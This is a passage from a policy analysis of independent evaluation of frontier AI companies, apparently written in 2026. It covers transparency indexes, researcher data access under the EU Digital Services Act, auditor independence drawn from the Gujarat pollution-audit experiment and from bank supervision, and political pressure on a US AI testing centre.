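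The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers had changed many of the items and added companies. Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for instance, revealed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025.

The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score 100 by publishing everything about a dangerous model. The scores also depend on effort, since companies that wrote their own reports did considerably better. Legislators can use the index as a list of facts that companies don't volunteer. Wan and colleagues expect market forces to bring no improvement on many of them, so a law would probably have to require companies to disclose them.

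Researchers who read a company's documents can also see when it weakens a promise. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that an outside review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. Outsiders find it much harder to establish whether a company keeps its remaining promises.

### How findings reach the people who make rules

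The EU's ban on "nudification" apps is one of the clearest cases of a rule that followed outside research. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus amendments to the AI Act in November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists no such ban among the main changes. After the Grok affair, 57 members of Parliament pushed for one, and France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia demanded it in the negotiations. The Commission admitted that existing law did not forbid AI systems that could make nudified images. Parliament gave final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

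The researchers' counts reached politicians. *Letting AI strip women is a new form of gender-based violence*, by the EPP Group, a political group in the European Parliament, cites a figure of 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, nearly half of them sexualised images of women. In the United States, a House committee's records include The New York Times's (2026) analysis of 525,000 images.

It is less clear that the research caused the ban. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, three days before AI Forensics published anything, and millions of people could already see the images. The research probably did more to show the scale of the problem. When X claimed to have fixed it, AI Forensics found that users could still get around the restrictions, which probably helped to keep up the pressure.

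#### Experts who write the rules

Researchers have more direct influence when a government asks them to help with drafting. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Rishi Bommasani, who had helped create the transparency index, was one of the lead writers of their report. Published in June 2025, it recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. All three appear in SB 53, which the governor signed that September. The group had also supported outside evaluation and a safe harbour for researchers, which would have demanded more of developers, but the law requires neither.

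The EU chose independent experts to lead the drafting of its code of practice. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who had argued in 2023 for giving outsiders access to advanced models, was a vice-chair of one working group. The final code commits signatories to outside evaluation. No single expert can take credit for the result, because the chairs had to take account of comments from hundreds of participants, including the developers.

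Researchers have also taken government jobs. Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR grew, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Jade Leung, a co-founder of GovAI who later worked at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of UK AISI and then the prime minister's adviser on AI. People like them can tell a minister which findings are reliable. That may matter more than another report, but their influence is almost impossible to measure from outside government.

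#### Summaries of the evidence

Few officials have time to read hundreds of papers, so the *International AI Safety Report* summarises them. Governments nominate experts to advise on it, and it makes no policy recommendations. This helps countries that disagree about regulation accept the same facts. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition treated AI cyberattacks largely as hypothetical, while the 2026 edition describes real incidents. But a yearly report goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

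#### Research that did not change a rule

Wan and colleagues say that the first transparency index, from October 2023, contributed to the AI Act's disclosure rules and to an American bill, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. The European Parliament had already proposed disclosure duties for foundation models that June, so the claim about the AI Act needs some caution, though the index may have influenced the details. Congress has not passed the bill.

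Publishing at the right time doesn't guarantee influence either. Epoch AI published its review of Mythos Preview on 11 June 2026, the day before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newer models. Outsiders can't tell whether public research influenced the decision, but the officials' complaint was about how Anthropic had responded to problems with Fable 5, which a review of hacking benchmarks could not have settled.

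### A right of access for vetted researchers

The EU has given researchers a legal right to data from social media companies, which could be a model for AI. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It creates two kinds of access. Platforms have to let qualified researchers use data that is already public. For data that is not public, the procedure is longer:

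1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, showing independence from commercial interests, sources of funding and the ability to keep the data secure. The project has to concern a systemic risk in the EU.
2. If the regulator approves the researcher, it sends the platform a request for the data.
3. The platform can ask for changes within 15 days if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
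4. The regulator decides, and the researcher has to publish the results free of charge.

Researchers could use this procedure only from 29 October 2025, so most of the experience so far concerns public data, and it has not been encouraging. That October the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made access too difficult. In December it issued the first fine under the act, against X for breaching transparency rules, according to the European Parliament's *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026). The fine was €120 million, and one of the breaches was obstructing researchers' access to public data. The largest platforms had been subject to these rules since August 2023, more than two years before the fine.

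Some AI products may already fall under Article 40. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) argues that it could cover models built into very large platforms, and AI Forensics and another non-profit, AlgorithmWatch, had already asked Microsoft for data on public use of its Copilot assistant. In January 2026, however, the act applied to Grok on X but not to Grok's own website and app, where people were making far more explicit images.

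A similar right covering AI developers would remove a serious weakness in current arrangements. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers controlled their own access programmes, so they could favour research that suited them or posed little commercial threat. They recommend that an independent body run the programme instead. The right could also give researchers data on how people use AI products, which none of the six developers they studied was sharing. This data would have to be shared as totals or anonymised samples, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages.

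The trade-secret objection would be a bigger obstacle to inspecting AI than it is to studying social media. A platform can share figures on how often a false story spread without revealing how its software works, but an AI developer could object that almost everything an inspector wants, from weights to training data, is a trade secret. A right of access modelled on Article 40 would therefore help researchers study use and harm much more than it would help them study dangerous abilities.

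### What outsiders can't find out

Several questions that matter to governments remain out of reach, even for a skilled research organisation with plenty of money:

- Can the model that a developer plans to release next month help someone attack a power grid?
- What are the company's internal agents doing, and does anyone monitor them?
- How easily could a foreign intelligence service steal the weights?
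- Did managers follow their own rules at the last release?
- How many people ask the product for help with a crime, and how many get it?

Vetted access could help answer the last question. Answering the others requires access to an unreleased model or to the company itself. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who have to wait for the commercial version can't detect a dangerous ability before release, when the developer could still hold the model back.

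Predicting the next model from the public trend works worst when a model is far ahead of that trend, which is when officials most need the prediction. An official using this method in March 2026 would have expected a model as good at exploiting flaws as Mythos Preview to arrive around November, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

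## Can inspectors stay independent of companies and of politics?

Researchers who work from public data can publish whatever they find, but inspectors who see an unreleased model usually depend on someone else for their pay, access or jobs. Any of these dependencies can distort a report, even if nobody lies.

When an evaluator depends on a company or government, readers can be led to underestimate a model's danger even if every published sentence is true. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model took over a simulated power station in two of ten attempts. If the evaluator hopes the developer will hire them again, they might write that the model succeeds "only occasionally". If they need the developer's permission to come back, they might agree to leave out how the attack worked, the detail that would have alarmed other experts. If they work for a government that wants its own AI companies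 to win, a superior might keep the result confidential but publish a similar one about a foreign model.

### Who pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on payment comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily had needed a yearly report from an outside auditor. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

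But the plants chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time). The required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
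2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

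Near the end, the engineers also checked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. These are the results for dust in the plants' smoke:

| Share of plants just within the legal limit (75–100% of it) | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant complying with the law. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement was not just due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

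The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The researchers belong to J-PAL, whose *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Gujarat adopted the reforms across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits which plant, and plants pay a fixed price.

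Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Higher pay would achieve little if plants could still bribe auditors unnoticed, and spot checks would achieve little if auditors could still win customers by being lenient.

Few AI evaluators are likely to invent results as crudely as Gujarat's auditors did. Credit ratings may be a closer comparison to AI evaluations, because they involve more judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

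### Which parts could work for AI?

Paying evaluators from a common fund would be the easiest part to copy. Anthropic now chooses and pays Accenture to evaluate it, an arrangement much like the old one in Gujarat. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so each company is the other's customer.

A common fund need not be very large. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so auditing each of the six companies in the White House accord twice a year would cost at least $12 million. By comparison, Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture. But whoever ran the fund could also put pressure on evaluators. If officials could cut an evaluator's grant after an unwelcome report, the evaluator would depend on politicians instead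 of a company.

Random assignment is harder for AI because so few assessors are qualified. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the experiment's first year, while OpenAI's pilots in November involve four assessors. If those four were the only ones available and each could work at only one company at a time, two of the six companies would have no assessor. The assessors also have different skills, so Goodfire could not easily take over an investigation planned for METR. For now, an independent body could choose an assessor with the right skills and no serious conflict of interest, and start choosing at random once it had several candidates for each job.

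Developers would also have to accept the assessor they were given. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a typical year. Some didn't submit because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. A voluntary American scheme would have even less power over a developer that disliked its assessor.

Repeat checks may be the most useful part, and in one respect they are easier for AI. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, but a saved model stays the same, so a second team could rerun a random selection of the first team's tests on it. But paying evaluators a bonus for matching the second team would be a mistake. Gujarat's engineers used standard methods to measure known pollutants, while two good AI evaluators may get different results because one writes better prompts. A bonus for agreement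 would discourage evaluators from trying attacks that nobody else had thought of.

Honest reports also help only if someone acts on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had water or electricity cut off at about 10% of the plants, so owners had good reason to fear an accurate reading. An American AI developer has less to fear, because officials have no general power to make developers fix the problems an evaluator finds.

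### Donations and personal ties

METR is funded by donations and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts of interest that it could not reduce. It takes no money from frontier developers but uses free access to their models. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, posts on an effective altruism forum, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, named this access as one of METR's conflicting incentives. Several developers had provided it even when METR was not evaluating one of their models. At the time, METR was also open to donations from developers' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by developers' employees or at their direction.

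The new rule is stricter, but it does not give METR more money. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, especially because AI companies' salaries were rising so fast. An evaluator who might apply for a much better-paid job at a developer next year has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, whoever funds METR.

Personal ties are harder to avoid than donations. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. Others in the field reply that it has always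 been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to testing its models. Both are probably right, but a rule against any past job, friend or spouse at an AI company would exclude many of the best evaluators. It makes more sense to disclose such ties and keep people off cases where those ties create a conflict.

Critics have also singled out some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has taken a strong interest in dangers from AI. Donors can shape research by choosing which questions to fund, even if they never comment on a finding. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, which lets readers look for this kind of influence. In October 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million for general support. That is more than twice the American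 testing centre's annual allocation, though the grant may have to last longer than a year. General support leaves Epoch AI free to choose its own projects, but an organisation that relies on one donor for so much of its income would struggle if it lost that donor's approval.

### The fight over what evaluators may publish

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to return. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

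On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over outside evaluators' reports, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and a week later it announced its agreement with METR, which gives Anthropic no veto. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it reviewed and approved reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secrets, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any large cuts.

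The two sources were anonymous and described bargaining positions, and the companies later settled for less control than they had reportedly wanted. The companies' fear that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival is reasonable. But the details needed to judge how dangerous a model is can be the ones a rival would want, so even a contract that lets a company remove only trade secrets can lead to arguments over the most important evidence. Anthropic's rule for new firms is the most worrying, because a firm without a reputation has the most to lose by insisting on an unwelcome conclusion.

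Reuters also reported two ideas for preventing leaks. One was to have company staff watch the evaluators. This could stop someone from copying a secret, but it would also show the company what the evaluators suspected, and employees might say less with a colleague in the room. The other was to stop evaluators from working at two companies at once. Each evaluator would then have only one source of inside access, so losing it would do them more harm. This rule would also hinder comparisons between companies like the one METR made in May, which used information from four of them.

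#### What happened to resident bank examiners

Bank examiners don't face the simplest form of this problem, because the law gives them access that banks can't refuse. Yet some still became deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its bank supervision. Beim reported in 2009 that supervisors' excessive deference to banks had made them less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. Staff were also afraid to speak up inside the New York Fed.

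Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, later said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy and then dismissed her. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. The New York Fed denied her account of the dismissal, and a judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. Interviews and one disputed case can't show how often deference changed a finding, but they show that a legal right of entry may not be enough. An examiner who works beside a bank's staff every day relies on them to explain how the bank works, and can gradually come to share their view of what counts as a serious problem.

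American bank regulators now move lead examiners to a different bank every few years. Rotation would suit AI evaluators too, but an evaluator who needs three months to understand a company's systems and leaves after a year spends a quarter of that time learning. Evaluation teams could be permanent, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, with members replaced one at a time.

### The American testing centre and the White House

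Government evaluators don't need a developer's money, but they still need a budget, and their superiors can replace them. The American testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. According to ABC News, the Trump administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has been acting director since. A centre with no permanent director is in a weak position to insist on publishing something the White House dislikes.

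The White House has also become more involved in running the centre. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. A month later, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

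Critics fear that the White House could get findings changed or toned down to please the AI industry. Nobody has shown publicly that this has happened, but an official can influence an inspection without ordering anyone to change a result. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, reviewed how its supervisors had handled the bank. Staff described pressure in earlier years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, though no formal policy required this. Barr, a Democratic appointee, had some reason to stress the change because a Republican appointee had led supervision in those years. Still, a testing centre under similar pressure could keep running more tests on a model until it was too late to affect the release.

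#### The case for being close to the White House

Supporters of the new arrangement say it could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. This is a serious argument. If the centre finds that a model due for release in a few days can attack power stations, a direct line to the White House could matter more than a report the following month.

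Britain's experience gives it some support. The taskforce that became UK AISI started in 2023 with £100 million, and its chairman reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. UK AISI is still part of a government department, yet it has built a large technical staff and published an embarrassing account of its own failed test. The American centre has moved closer to political leaders but does not yet have a comparable budget or a permanent director.

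An unwritten reporting line is a problem in itself because it may leave no record of who asked for a change. A written rule could keep most of the benefits. Under it, the centre would send urgent findings to the White House immediately, but its director would decide what to publish, and anyone who wanted to remove something would have to give a reason in writing.

#### What did the centre stop publishing?

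ABC News's report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad. NIST lists several publications from the second half of 2026, including the assessments of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and the draft guide to measuring uplift.

Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, reported on 10 June that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading AI models' capabilities. The halt seems to have been narrower than that, as the centre's later public assessments cover three models, all Chinese. NIST lists no report devoted to an American model since the test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, although the list leaves out some of the centre's work. The public had therefore probably learned little from the centre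 about individual American models in the 18 months before the reported instruction. In August members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain systems performed. Outsiders can't tell exactly which reports the instruction covers without seeing its text.

This record suggests that the centre still publishes assessments of Chinese open-weight models and general guidance, but keeps its findings on leading American models confidential. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because developers share unreleased models in confidence and a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But those reasons don't justify withholding even a short summary after a model's release. An American hospital can read the government's findings on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, but not equivalent findings on the American model it is more likely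 to use.

Cairncross's office has also refused to release key documents about the secret testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross would therefore supervise some of the centre's staff while his office withholds from the public the rules they work under.

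### Federal research centres and published criteria

Some proposals would add assessors who are independent of both AI companies and the officials who make the final decision. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director helps set the classified standard for dangerous models and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding independent assessors from federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE, while leaving the final decision to government agencies. These centres do research for government agencies under contracts that restrict outside work, so they would not need money from the developers they assessed. They also already have secure buildings and staff with the right clearances.

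This would deal with commercial pressure better than with political pressure. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. An assessor that repeatedly disagreed with the NSA could worry about its other defence contracts. The centres would have some protection if they had fixed terms and could tell Congress when an agency rejected their advice. The extra step would also take time, which matters when the government has a model for at most 30 days.

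The same proposal would have NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive powerful models early. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a rule might admit any company that supplies electricity to more than a million people. A rejected company could cite the rule, and officials would find it harder to favour a political ally.

### Accreditation and its limits

Brundage and colleagues want a programme to accredit AI auditors, with different levels and specialities, and a separate non-profit body to oversee them. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Certificates alone would not be enough. Auditors in Gujarat already had them and could lose them for cheating, but reported false readings anyway until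 someone began checking their work.

The proposed oversight body would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. That board inspects a selection of audits and can punish auditors, although companies still choose and pay their auditors. One case supports making inspectors wait before they join a firm they have inspected. The accounting firm KPMG hired former members of the board's staff and obtained secret information about which of its audits the board would inspect. KPMG then altered some of its past work, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams.

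The board is also subject to political pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members. After changes of president, the commission removed one chairman in 2021 and asked a later one to resign in 2025. An AI oversight body whose standards needed government approval, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would face some of the same pressure.

A public register of evaluations would make pressure of any kind easier to notice. Medicine adopted this approach because drug companies could run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish trials that were not registered before they began. An AI evaluator could record the subject and planned finishing date of each test before starting it, with a code name for any model that was still secret. The testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by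 May 2026. With a register, Congress could have seen which ones produced no public report and asked why.
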